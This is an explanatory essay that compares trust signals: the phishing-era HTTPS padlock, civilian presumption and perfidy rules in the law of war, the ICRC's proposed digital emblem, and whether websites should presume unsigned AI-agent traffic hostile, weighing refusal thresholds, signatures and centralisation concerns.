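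This belief gave phishers a reason to want a padlock, and padlocks were getting cheaper. At the end of 2015, Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, checking only that the applicant controlled the domain. Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate seller, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the domain name by March 2017, and estimated from a sample that about 97% of them belonged to phishing sites.

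PhishLabs tracked how many phishing sites used HTTPS:

| Period | Phishing sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Less than 5% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | About 25% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 84% |

Some phishing pages got the padlock without deliberately imitating honest sites. Web hosts increasingly set up HTTPS for every customer, so a phishing page on a hacked website gets that site's padlock. Either way, the padlock lost its value as a sign of honesty. Taylor notes that a great deal of phishing relied on people trusting it.

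In January 2017, Chrome began to display "Not secure" on unencrypted (HTTP) pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Google reported that month that 76% of Chrome's traffic on Android was encrypted, up from 42% about two years earlier. The warnings contributed to this increase, as did free certificates, which made it easier for sites to switch to HTTPS. Encryption protected people from eavesdropping and from tampering with pages in transit, but it couldn't protect someone who typed a password into a phisher's encrypted site.

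In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google explained why Chrome would drop the padlock. More than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the icon meant. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol in September 2023 but kept the "Not secure" warning. Because HTTPS was almost universal, only the few sites without it needed a label, which described the connection rather than the site owner's intentions.

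## Civilian signals in the law of war

Google dropped the padlock icon after phishing sites adopted it. Armies can't drop the red cross or the white flag as easily, because wounded soldiers and civilians would have no substitute. The law of war forbids certain false signals and sets a default rule for people and buildings that an attacker can't identify.

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. It had 174 member states in June 2024, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so it has to follow only the rules that are also customary law, which applies to every state.

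Article 44 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires fighters on land to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one, which they usually do by wearing a uniform. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly. Civilians don't have to send any signal. This differs from identification friend or foe (IFF) in air defence, where friendly aircraft send the signal and a silent aircraft is unknown.

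### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar rule for objects, but only for those that normally serve civilian purposes, which include houses, schools and places of worship but not airfields. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a school for military action must therefore presume that it isn't.

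The presumption is a default rule, not an estimate of how many unidentified people are harmless. Suppose soldiers enter a village and know from reliable intelligence that 60 of the 100 men there are fighters. If they see a man without a uniform or a weapon and know nothing else about him, he is probably a fighter. The Protocol still forbids them to shoot him on that basis. It also states that the presence of fighters doesn't deprive a population of its civilian character.

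Evidence can overcome the presumption. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. But the presumption helps only when attackers notice that they are in doubt. It could do little for Iran Air Flight 655, because the attackers believed they were firing at a fighter.

### States that dispute the presumption

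Britain and France accept the presumption but limit its scope. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule doesn't override commanders' duty to protect their troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of its troops when it joined in 2001.

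The United States went further in its 2015 Law of War Manual, which stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, recounts this position. The Department of Defense reversed it in July 2023. Another Lieber Institute article quotes the new text, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information "indicates that the persons or objects are military objectives".

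These versions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a drone crew sees a man digging beside a road at night and is 80% sure he is planting a bomb. Read literally, Article 50 forbids a strike, because a 20% chance of error is a doubt. A British commander would ask whether the doubt is substantial, and an American commander would ask whether the information indicates a military target. None of the texts specifies how sure the commander must be.

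Writing for the Lieber Institute, a lawyer who used to advise US commanders objected to the 2023 change to the manual mainly because some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so an adviser has to be able to explain how much certainty is enough. A percentage in the manual would probably not solve this, since crews can't measure their certainty that precisely. Still, the objection shows that two armies can both accept the presumption and apply very different standards.

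### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means persuading enemies that the law of war protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with intent to betray their trust. The article's examples are pretending to surrender, to negotiate under a white flag, to be wounded, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral country.

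Most other deception is legal. The Protocol lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. They mislead the enemy about military facts, such as where a unit is, but don't exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

| Deception | What the enemy believes | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| An army puts up inflatable tanks | A tank unit is nearby | Yes, it is a ruse |
| Soldiers raise a white flag, then shoot the troops who come to meet them | The law forbids firing at people who are surrendering | No, it is perfidy |
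| Soldiers dressed as farmers walk up to a patrol and shoot at it, killing two people | The law protects civilians | No, it is perfidy |
| Soldiers attack in the enemy's uniform | They are on the same side | No, Article 39 forbids it, but it isn't perfidy |

An enemy uniform is a false identity signal, but it doesn't claim any legal protection, so a separate rule covers it.

Perfidy also requires that the deception lead to someone's death or injury, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Lawyers disagree about whether capture is enough where the Protocol doesn't apply. Deception that damages only property, or has effects only in cyberspace, doesn't count. A spy in civilian clothes who gathers information and harms nobody doesn't commit perfidy either, but can't claim prisoner-of-war status if caught.

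The rule on protective emblems is stricter, because Article 38 forbids their improper use whether or not anyone is harmed. In July 2008, for example, Colombian soldiers posing as humanitarian workers flew to a meeting with FARC guerrillas, who handed over 15 hostages. One soldier wore the red cross. The soldiers captured two guerrillas and nobody died, so whether this was perfidy depends on whether capture is enough, which is disputed. Misusing the emblem was unlawful either way, because a similar ban applies in civil wars. President Álvaro Uribe apologised to the ICRC.

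### A warship under a false flag

Traditional naval law allows a warship to fly a false flag while it approaches or escapes from an enemy, as long as it raises its own flag before it fires. Article 39 forbids the use of neutral flags in war but leaves the existing rules on flags at sea unchanged.

On 19 November 1941 the Australian cruiser Sydney came across the German raider Kormoran, which was disguised as the Dutch merchant ship Straat Malakka. The Sydney came within about a mile and asked for the ship's secret sign, a code the real Straat Malakka would have known. The Germans couldn't answer. According to the German survivors, they lowered the Dutch flag, raised their own and opened fire within seconds. The Sydney sank with all 645 people on board, and the Kormoran sank later.

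If the survivors' account is accurate, the Germans followed the rule. But the deception closely resembled feigning civilian status, and a flag raised seconds before the first shell gives the enemy no real chance to react. The best defence of the exception is that a merchant flag never guaranteed a ship safe passage. Warships may stop and search merchant ships, so a careful captain can treat the flag as an unverified claim and keep away until someone has checked it.

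The exception also has limits. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a non-binding restatement of naval law by a group of experts, states that warships may never pose as hospital ships or as passenger ships carrying civilians.

### Signals that display protection and signals that create it

A red cross on a hospital roof shows attackers that the law protects the hospital, but the protection doesn't depend on the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, compare the emblem to a lighthouse that lights up the "often-invisible protection the law affords". An attacker who recognises an unmarked hospital must still spare it. The Protocol states this principle explicitly for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. States may mark them with three bright orange circles, but a missing mark doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to protect them.

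*Digital Emblems*, an IETF draft by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), notes that most humanitarian medical charities use their own logos, even when they could use the red cross. Customary law gives their hospitals the same protection as long as a soldier can reasonably understand what the logo means.

Marking still matters in practice, because soldiers can't deliberately spare a hospital they don't recognise. For this reason, the Protocol recommends that medical ships carry the emblem.

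Other signals do change what the enemy may do. Soldiers who are able to fight are lawful targets until they clearly surrender, and the surrender itself creates their protection.

| Signal | Legal position without it |
|---|---|
| A red cross on a hospital | The hospital keeps its protection |
| Orange circles on a dam | The dam keeps its protection |
| The enemy's prior consent to a medical flight over territory it controls | The flight loses its full protection. If the crew strayed there by mistake or in an emergency, the enemy must make reasonable efforts to order a landing and allow time to comply before attacking |
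| Openly carried weapons, if a fighter can't otherwise stand out from civilians | A captured fighter loses prisoner-of-war status but must receive equivalent protections |
| A clear surrender by an able-bodied soldier | The enemy may continue to attack |

A missing signal therefore has legal consequences only in the last three rows. In the first two, it can at most help explain why an attacker made an honest mistake. Even in the third and fourth rows, the people concerned keep some protection.

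### Why the law punishes imitation

A fighter who poses as a civilian gains an advantage only because the enemy is trying to obey the law. If the attack succeeds, other soldiers learn that people who look like civilians may be dangerous, and they start shooting earlier. The next person who approaches them is probably a real civilian. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* describes the purpose of the ban on perfidy as preventing this kind of bad faith from eroding the law's protections.

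During the invasion of Iraq, for example, a man in a taxi stopped at an American checkpoint near Najaf on 29 March 2003 and waved to the soldiers for help. When they approached, he detonated a bomb, killing himself and four soldiers. Iraq's government identified him as an army officer, and its vice-president announced that such attacks would become routine. Human Rights Watch condemned the attack as perfidy.

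Two days later, American soldiers at another checkpoint in the area fired at a vehicle full of women and children. The US military reported seven deaths, while a Washington Post reporter at the scene counted ten. The military said the driver had ignored warning shots, but the reporter heard an officer shout that his men had not fired a warning shot soon enough. The military cited recent attacks when it defended the soldiers' conduct, though nobody can prove that the soldiers would have waited longer without the taxi bombing.

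To stop one side's abuse from spreading, Article 51 keeps each side bound by its duties towards civilians even when the other side commits violations. Soldiers therefore still had to presume that the people in the next car were civilians. But a legal duty doesn't remove the fear that makes soldiers fire early. Preventing fighters from posing as civilians would remove it, and that requires a credible threat of punishment.

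In practice the threat of punishment is weak. A suicide bomber dies in the attack, so the threat can deter only those who plan and order it. A 2002 commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, a legal research service, found no international case law on perfidy in civil wars, but it mentions a decision by Nigeria's Supreme Court that rebels must not pose as civilians during military operations. In that case, which followed the country's civil war of 1967 to 1970, the court upheld a rebel officer's conviction for killing someone while in civilian clothes.

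The American manual of 2015 argued that a presumption of civilian status encourages fighters to hide among civilians, which could put more civilians in danger. The claim about hiding is plausible, because hiding works better if the enemy hesitates. But giving up the presumption would expose every real civilian to the suspicion that fighters had created. The presumption and the ban on perfidy depend on each other, because the presumption gives fighters more reason to pose as civilians, and soldiers face more danger in following it when many fighters do so.

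### The digital emblem

A painted cross can mark a hospital but not the server that holds its patient records. In 2022 hackers broke into ICRC servers containing personal data on more than 515,000 people. In May 2026 another attack exposed the UN World Food Programme's data on about 600,000 households in Gaza, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

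The ICRC began work on a digital emblem in 2020. Its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after almost four years of consultations. The emblem is a signed statement that certain internet addresses belong to protected services. It doesn't block attacks, and it creates no new protection because the law already forbids parties to a conflict from deleting or encrypting a hospital's patient data.

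In the format that Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, proposed to the IETF, the main contents of a hospital's emblem might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://hospital.example",
  "assets": ["records.hospital.example"],
  "nbf": 1796083200,
  "exp": 1798675200,
  "emb": { "prp": ["protective"] }
}
```

The "iss" line names the organisation that issues the emblem, and "assets" lists what the emblem protects. The next two lines make it valid for thirty days from 1 December 2026, and the last line gives its purpose. The hospital may not mark an address it also uses for unprotected services, so it couldn't put an emblem on a server it shares with an army headquarters.

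A military hacker who plans to attack the server would check the emblem in several steps:

1. The hacker's software looks for an emblem under the server's name. The IETF group plans to use the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses.
2. It checks the signature, the dates and whether the emblem covers this server.
3. It checks that the key belongs to the hospital. The hospital ties the key to its domain through a certificate in a public log, so it can't later deny that the key was its own.
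4. It looks for endorsements. A health ministry, for example, could sign a statement that the hospital may issue emblems, and could restrict the addresses they cover or how long they last.

Linker's draft ranks the results, from an emblem with no signature up to one endorsed by an authority that the hacker's side trusts. It strongly advises against accepting an emblem supported only by a signature from an untrusted key.

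ADEM has no central body that decides which authorities to trust. This suits states that would never accept a common gatekeeper, but in war an attacker may not trust a hospital's most obvious endorser, which is the enemy government. ADEM allows several endorsements, so a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation could add its own. But a ministry could also vouch for a military server, much as Lingo Telecom vouched for a false phone number, and the server would pass every check.

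### Checking an emblem without being noticed

Looking at a red cross on a roof doesn't alert anyone inside the building, but a digital check for an emblem could alert the target because the server that answers the query might record it. An army could then put emblems on its servers and treat every check as a warning of an attack. Fainchtein and colleagues conclude that attackers will look for emblems only if they are confident that targets can't fake them and won't notice the check.

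One solution is to hide the check among many similar ones. DNS should help, because ordinary visitors look up the same names all the time. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) goes further and presents a prototype of a token that someone can check without the marked device or anyone else detecting the check.

Secret checks make it harder to hold attackers to account. After an attack, a hospital might be able to prove that its emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker saw it, because the design is meant to prevent any record of the check.

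Secrecy can also hide misuse. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) considers an autonomous drone that finds a digital emblem on a target and decides not to attack. The drone's communications may be too limited to report the decision to its operators, in which case nobody investigates whether the emblem was justified. Witnesses can at least photograph an ammunition truck painted with a red cross. The paper asks why anyone should trust an emblem if nobody can detect or punish its misuse.

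### The fear of marking easy targets

Critics worry that emblems would give attackers a list of "soft targets", as SecurityWeek reported in 2022. Hospitals often have weak security and urgently need their data, which makes them attractive to criminals who demand ransoms. Some governments may also want to attack particular aid organisations because of the people they help.

Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit responsible for arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that people might have had the same fear in 1864, when states adopted the red cross. He said marked ambulances proved safer than unmarked ones. This is encouraging but not strong evidence about the internet. An army that shot at an ambulance in the 1860s risked retaliation against its own wounded, but a criminal gang has no hospitals that could be attacked in return. Software can also search thousands of servers for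 emblems in a few minutes, while a painted cross is visible only to people nearby.

Because of this danger, the IETF draft requires that hospitals be able to judge the risk for themselves and remove their emblems. Letting an emblem expire isn't enough, because an old copy would still identify the server as a hospital's. After a proper removal, nobody should be able to tell whether the server ever had an emblem. A hospital could therefore have no emblem because it never installed one or because it felt safer without it, and the law would protect it equally in both cases.

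### Status in late 2026

The digital emblem is still a prototype. The ICRC presented it in Geneva on 9 July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it. Swissinfo reports that further testing will take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) adds that it is still undecided who could certify an organisation as humanitarian.

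The technical standard is also at an early stage. The IETF created a working group in 2025 and asked it to write a list of requirements, an architecture and a protocol, in that strict order. The group's schedule on the IETF website called for a final review of the requirements by November 2025. In July 2026 the requirements were still a draft, and IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed no other document that the group had adopted.

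States would then have to add the emblem to the law of war. They could negotiate a new protocol, but amending the technical annex to Additional Protocol I would be faster. The annex already describes the flashing blue light that identifies medical aircraft at night. Gisel expects that legal recognition would oblige states to act against misuse, such as putting an emblem on a military server. That duty would fill a gap in the ban on perfidy, which doesn't apply to deception whose effects stay within cyberspace.

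## Whether unsigned traffic should be presumed hostile

In war, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A website could adopt the opposite default for AI agents and refuse any that don't sign their requests. It would then be presuming that unsigned agents are hostile unless other evidence shows otherwise.

The argument for this presumption has four premises:

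1. **Honest agents can sign cheaply.** An operator needs only a key, a domain and a small change to its software.
2. **Hostile agents won't or can't sign.** A signature would tie them to a record of what they did.
3. **Refusing an honest unsigned agent costs little.** The user can visit the site by hand, and the operator can start signing.
4. **Sites can tell agents from people.** Human visitors have no key, so a site must be able to exempt them.

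The argument needs all four premises. If honest agents can't easily sign, or hostile ones sign too, a missing signature is weak evidence about an agent. If the site can't tell agents from people, it will refuse its human customers. And even if an unsigned agent is probably hostile, refusing it is a mistake when the few honest ones are valuable enough to outweigh the harm from the rest.

### The cost of signing

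Signing takes little computation, and many developers don't have to write the code themselves. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs the agents' browser traffic, and that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for signatures. A hobbyist can therefore rent a browser that signs its traffic. For now, AgentCore uses one key for the whole service, so the signature identifies Amazon's service, not the hobbyist.

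Getting sites to trust a signature is harder than producing one. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises Cloudflare's lists of verified bots and signed agents as centralised. To be listed, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes entries that become inactive. A small agent can therefore sign every request correctly and still not be recognised by sites that rely on these lists.

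Even Google, whose engineer Sandor Major co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, signs only some of its agent's requests. A site that refused every unsigned request would turn away genuine visits from Google's agent.

Operators would probably start signing if enough sites refused unsigned agents, just as most large email senders began to authenticate their mail once Gmail required it. This is a good reason to announce a deadline for signing, but it doesn't make today's unsigned agents hostile. Google applied its strictest rules only to bulk senders. A similar rule for the web would require signatures from programs that make thousands of requests and exempt an assistant that buys one pair of headphones.

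### Whether attackers will sign

Hostile agents can sign, because anyone with a domain can publish a key. If a new domain costs $10 and a thief can place 20 fraudulent orders before the shop blocks it, signing costs the thief 50 cents per order, which won't deter someone stealing $180 headphones.

Perhaps most attackers currently don't sign their requests. An attacker gains nothing by signing at a site that admits unsigned visitors anyway. But if the site starts to refuse unsigned agents, an attacker needs a signature to get in, so the presumption weakens the pattern it relies on. In the example with 1,000 requests, the hostile share of signed requests could then rise from 1.3% to 13.6%. A shop that had relaxed its other checks for signed requests would lose more to fraud.

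The best reply is that a signed attacker is easier to handle than an unsigned one. The shop can block the attacker's address and give every new signer a low spending limit until that signer has built up a good record. This would work, at least against thieves who want to place large orders. But most of the protection comes from the limits and the record, and the shop can put a low limit on unsigned visitors too. Low limits for newcomers also restrict honest operators who have just started.

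### The cost of refusing an honest agent

Most shops still lose few sales by refusing agents. Agents placed less than 1% of orders over the Black Friday weekend, and some of their users would have bought the item themselves. Amazon apparently accepts this loss. It has blocked Meta's Muse, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI. But Amazon can expect its customers to come back on their own, while an assistant refused by one small shop among dozens will probably buy from the next one.

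The harm from presuming unsigned traffic hostile is also likely to grow. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part.

Some of the cost falls on people other than the site and the agent's user. The IETF draft on anonymous bot authentication lists programs that act in the public interest and that sites might want to block:

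- programs that track law enforcement activity on government sites
- programs that check job or housing sites for discrimination
- programs that compare prices between shops

At the Montréal meeting on Web Bot Auth, Daniel Gillmor described a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. The bot has a legitimate purpose, but it has to stay anonymous because a shop that recognised it could show it different prices, and the test would fail. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling and said that enabling a site to block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome, according to the notes from IETF (2025).

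A site is usually entitled to choose its visitors, and it can turn some away without presuming that they are hostile. A publisher can refuse agents because they skip its advertisements, while accepting that they mean no harm. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes blocks for security reasons from deliberate decisions to exclude agents, and from cases where a site mistakes an agent for a scraper. A site that labels all of these visitors hostile will overestimate how often it is attacked, and may buy protection it doesn't need.

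### Telling agents from people

The best evidence that sites could recognise agents comes from *Whose Agent Are You?* by Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They recorded how six systems (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) set up encrypted connections, put requests together and behaved in the browser. They gave these details to a decision tree, a program that classifies visitors through a series of simple tests. It identified the agents with 100% accuracy and also distinguished them from people and ordinary crawlers.

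Wang and colleagues found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished all seven of their agents from people. Browser fingerprints, the technical details a browser reveals about itself, were much less useful when several agents shared them.

A classifier that makes no mistakes on 300 human visits in an experiment could plausibly still have a true error rate for people as high as 1%. On a site with a million human visits a day, that rate would mean 10,000 wrongly refused visits. In the example with 1,000 requests, it would add five requests from people to the 115 unsigned ones from agents. About 79% of this group would still be hostile, so it would be reasonable to suspect it, but refusing the whole group would turn away five human customers who had done nothing wrong.

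Both experiments also tested well-known agents. A thief can write a program that imitates human typing and pauses, and if it succeeds, the site will never ask it for a signature. The rule would then mostly catch agents that don't disguise themselves, which are more likely to be honest. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, notes that sites that want to exclude bots from their visitor statistics would still have to guess which visitors are unidentified bots.

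An agent that operates the user's own browser is even harder to recognise. Loosemore points out that it may present the same cookies, account and device details as the user. Its behaviour may sometimes reveal that it is an agent, but can't reliably show whether the user authorised its actions.

Defenders can avoid the problem by presuming hostility only at addresses that people don't use, such as one a shop provides for programs to look up its stock. The presumption is most defensible there. Many services already require programs to present a key at such addresses, but they refuse a program without one because it hasn't met the conditions of entry, and they don't need to judge its intentions.

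### A threshold for refusing

Since the cost of a mistake varies so much, a site needs a way to weigh it against the probability that a visitor is hostile. Let p be that probability, let C be the cost of refusing an honest visitor, and let L be the loss from admitting a hostile one. The expected costs are:

refusing: (1 − p)C

admitting: pL

The site should refuse when admitting costs more, which means pL > (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives

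p > C/(C + L).

The shop's profit margin rule is a special case. Refusing an honest buyer of the $200 headphones costs the shop $20 in profit, and accepting a thief costs it $180, so the threshold is 20/(20 + 180), or 10%.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so C can be set to 1. If a hostile visitor who reads a page causes a loss of 0.1, the site should refuse only visitors who are more than 91% likely to be hostile. If a visitor wants to move money and the possible loss is 100, the threshold is about 1%.

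The table applies the rule to the example with 1,000 requests, using invented losses and assuming that 95% of honest agents and 5% of hostile ones sign. The second-to-last column shows what the shop should do with an unsigned request if it can't tell agents from people. The last column shows what it should do if it can tell them apart and the request comes from an agent.

| Action | Loss (L) | Refuse above | Signed request (1.3% hostile) | Unsigned, sender unclear (15.4%) | Unsigned, from an agent (82.6%) |
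|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page | 0.1 | 91% | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Post a review | 1 | 50% | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
| Reserve an item without paying | 10 | 9% | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Move money | 100 | 1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the first and last rows, the signature does not change what the shop should do. The shop should let an unsigned agent read a page even though the agent is probably hostile, and it should not let an average signed agent move money without further checks.

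If the shop can recognise agents, a signature changes the right decision whenever the possible loss is between about 0.2 and 76 times the loss from refusing an honest visitor. If it can't, the range starts at about 5.5. These ranges are wide, so a signature can be very useful for ordinary actions such as posting and reserving.

However, they depend on hostile agents rarely signing. If 60% of them sign, 13.6% of signed requests are hostile, compared with 7.1% of all unsigned requests. With a threshold of 9% for reservations, the shop would then refuse signed requests and admit unsigned ones. Agents would lose access by signing, which would give honest ones a good reason to stop.

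A shop can let an assistant with a good record move money, but a signature alone isn't enough. For example, an assistant with two fraudulent orders out of 400 has a fraud rate of 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold.

One limit of the rule is that a single value of p doesn't fit the whole site. Thieves are more common at the checkout than on a page about the shop's history, so the shop should estimate p separately for each action.

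Second, C includes only what the site itself loses. A shop may gain by refusing a program that would send customers to a cheaper competitor. C is then negative, and under the rule the shop should refuse the program even if it is certainly harmless. The same is true of a landlord's website that blocks a test for discrimination. A site can use the rule to work out what is in its own interest, but whether it should be free to act on that interest is a question for law and public policy.

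### Three other defaults

Meunier and Major reject any inference from a missing signature. They let the client choose whether to sign, and the site choose how to treat signed and unsigned requests. They reason that most web requests carry no signature, and that sites already had to decide what to do with visitors they couldn't identify. Sites can keep using network addresses, their own lists and reputation systems. If a site can't check a signature, it should handle the request as it would have before, without treating the sender as trusted. An agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use the protocol.

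This default puts no pressure on anyone to sign, so it is sensible for a voluntary standard, but it gives little help to a shop deciding whether to accept an unsigned order.

In an April 2026 post on moving past the division between bots and humans, Cloudflare recommends that sites judge traffic by its behaviour. It suggests asking whether the traffic is an attack, whether a crawler's load is proportionate to the visitors it sends back, whether a customer is likely to connect from a new country, and whether someone is cheating the site's advertisers. A site can ask these questions without knowing whether the visitor is a person. Nottingham similarly observes that a site can deal with excessive traffic without identifying the sender if it defines abuse by behaviour.

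Judging behaviour works well against a program that makes 10,000 requests a minute, since the load is a problem whoever sends it. It works less well against a thief who places a single order with a stolen card, because the shop has very little behaviour to judge before the damage is done.

Loosemore, in his briefing *Know Your Agent*, proposes limiting the action. A service would make three checks before any important step:

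1. Is there a valid signature from the agent's operator?
2. Does the user's permission cover this exact action, and is it still valid?
3. Is the action within the service's own limits?

Loosemore is as strict as any defender of the presumption towards agents that declare themselves, and his diagram includes the words "No signature, no entry". But he expects many agents to look like ordinary customers, so he would apply the limits to everyone. He also advises services to treat a valid login as evidence of who controls the account, not proof that a person clicked the button.

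Limits are effective because they raise the threshold. If a spending cap reduces the possible loss from 100 to 1, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. The shop can then accept an unsigned request with a 15.4% chance of being hostile, although it knows no more about the sender than before.

Limits on single actions don't help when the harm comes from the number of actions. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service that files them. People were using the AI in this case, but agents acting on their own could cause the same problem. Each objection may be legitimate, so limiting what any one of them can do won't reduce the backlog. Publishers face another difficulty because they can't undo an agent's reading of an article.

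The three defaults each suit a different problem, and a shop can combine them. It could let unsigned visitors read its pages without drawing any conclusion from the missing signature, slow down any visitor who makes too many requests, and cap what a new customer can spend.

### The centralisation objection

A shop that combines these defaults doesn't need to require signatures. Critics of Web Bot Auth worry that many sites will do so anyway, and that a voluntary signal will become compulsory. This could happen in several steps:

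1. Large operators sign first, because they have the engineers to do it and a reputation to protect.
2. Sites give signed agents better treatment, such as higher request limits.
3. As more agents sign, sites lose less by refusing the rest, and many begin to do so.
4. New operators then need a signature and also the approval of whoever decides which signatures sites accept.

Nottingham describes the fear that all bots might eventually need to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce. In some markets, the higher barriers to entry could push the web towards centralisation. He reports this concern without endorsing it. His draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired on 3 October 2026 without a new version.

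*webbotauth* (2025), a summary of the July 2025 session that led to the working group, already records worries about a "consolidating force" that would push people towards services providing this kind of function. In Montréal four months later, Gillmor argued that bots and sites might keep trying to outwit each other with or without signatures, in which case the overall effect of Web Bot Auth would be to create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to manage and asked the group to focus on independent ones with few resources. Nottingham acknowledged at the same meeting that bots build up a reputation over time, which could favour established ones.

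The main reply is that sites already block visitors, and do it crudely. Most block unwanted bots by IP address, which also affects everyone else who uses the address, possibly long after the bot has gone. Nottingham notes that people blocked by mistake have little recourse, because they don't learn why or what to do about it. Cloudflare defends anonymous credentials on similar grounds, arguing that "gates already exist" and that the alternatives reveal more about visitors.

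Blocking by IP address also favours large firms. A company that owns its addresses can build a reputation for them, while a small operator on a rented cloud server loses its reputation whenever it has to move. With a signature, the operator could change providers and remain recognisable, which Nottingham describes as levelling the playing field.

This reply is convincing if signatures replace blocking by IP address. If sites require both, a small operator faces two barriers instead of one. This is plausible, because Google advises sites to keep checking addresses by default and to use signatures as a supplement. Nottingham leaves open whether authentication would make it easier or harder to limit the harm from a web that requires bots to identify themselves.

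Who controls the lists also matters. An IETF background presentation for the Montréal meeting distinguishes two kinds of choke point: decisions about whom to admit, which already exist on the web, and organisations that everyone relies on to establish a bot's identity, which would be new. Under its charter, the IETF working group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". Web Bot Auth itself has no central authority, since any operator can publish a key on its own domain. The risk comes from sites that let Cloudflare or a few similar companies choose which signers to accept.

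According to Nottingham, some people oppose giving sites finer control over bots because they see bots as a check on powerful websites and fear that better blocking would strengthen those sites. He adds that some bots can also have disproportionate power over the sites they visit.

The objection is strongest against a general presumption of hostility, because if most sites refuse unsigned agents, whoever approves signers decides which agents people can use. Where a signature only brings higher rate limits, an operator without one can still reach the site, although more slowly.

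### Asking, restricting and refusing

A site can also respond in stages. The draft on anonymous bot authentication describes one such approach, which others have proposed. The site first looks for visitors that behave like bots, then restricts their access unless they authenticate with an identity it accepts. A missing signature counts against a visitor only after it has behaved like a bot and the site has asked it to authenticate.

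A shop could proceed as follows:

1. **Admit.** Anyone may read the product pages at a normal pace, with or without a signature.
2. **Ask.** If a visitor requests pages unusually fast, or wants to place a large order, the shop holds back the page and asks for a signature. The error page can offer a login or a puzzle, so that a human customer has another way to continue. The shop could also accept an anonymous credential.
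3. **Restrict.** A visitor who provides none of these can make fewer requests and spend less. For an expensive order, the shop asks the account holder to confirm by phone.
4. **Refuse.** If the risk is still too high, the shop refuses that order but lets the visitor continue to browse.

A missing signature is more informative if the shop has asked for one. Suppose it asks 100 honest and 100 hostile agents to sign, and 80 of the honest ones and 20 of the hostile ones do. Of the 100 that don't sign, 80% are hostile. If only five honest agents and one hostile one can sign, 99 of the 194 that don't sign are hostile. That is 51%, barely more than the 50% the shop started with. Asking is therefore of little use as a test until most honest agents have keys, although it does tell operators what the shop wants.

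The extra work for agents that sign can be small. Meunier and Major suggest that a busy site check one signature and then issue a temporary pass for later requests. The pass shouldn't last longer than the signature or allow more than the signature covered, since anyone who steals it could use it.

Restricting can be much cheaper than either admitting or refusing. Suppose an unsigned visitor wants to move money and has a 15.4% chance of being hostile. With C = 1 and L = 100, admitting the request costs 15.4 on average, and refusing it costs about 0.85. Now suppose that a confirmation by phone costs an honest customer 0.05 in lost time and stops 99% of thefts. The expected cost is

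0.846 × 0.05 + 0.154 × 0.01 × 100,

or about 0.2. The shop keeps most of its honest customers and loses little to theft. A confirmation won't work as well if the thief also controls the customer's phone, or if customers approve every message without reading it.

Sites can already make some of these distinctions. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate settings for search, agent and training bots for all its customers, and protection for pages with advertisements. Later that year, Cloudflare added a way to act against one user of a shared agent. A publisher can therefore keep agents away from its advertising pages and still let them renew a subscription.

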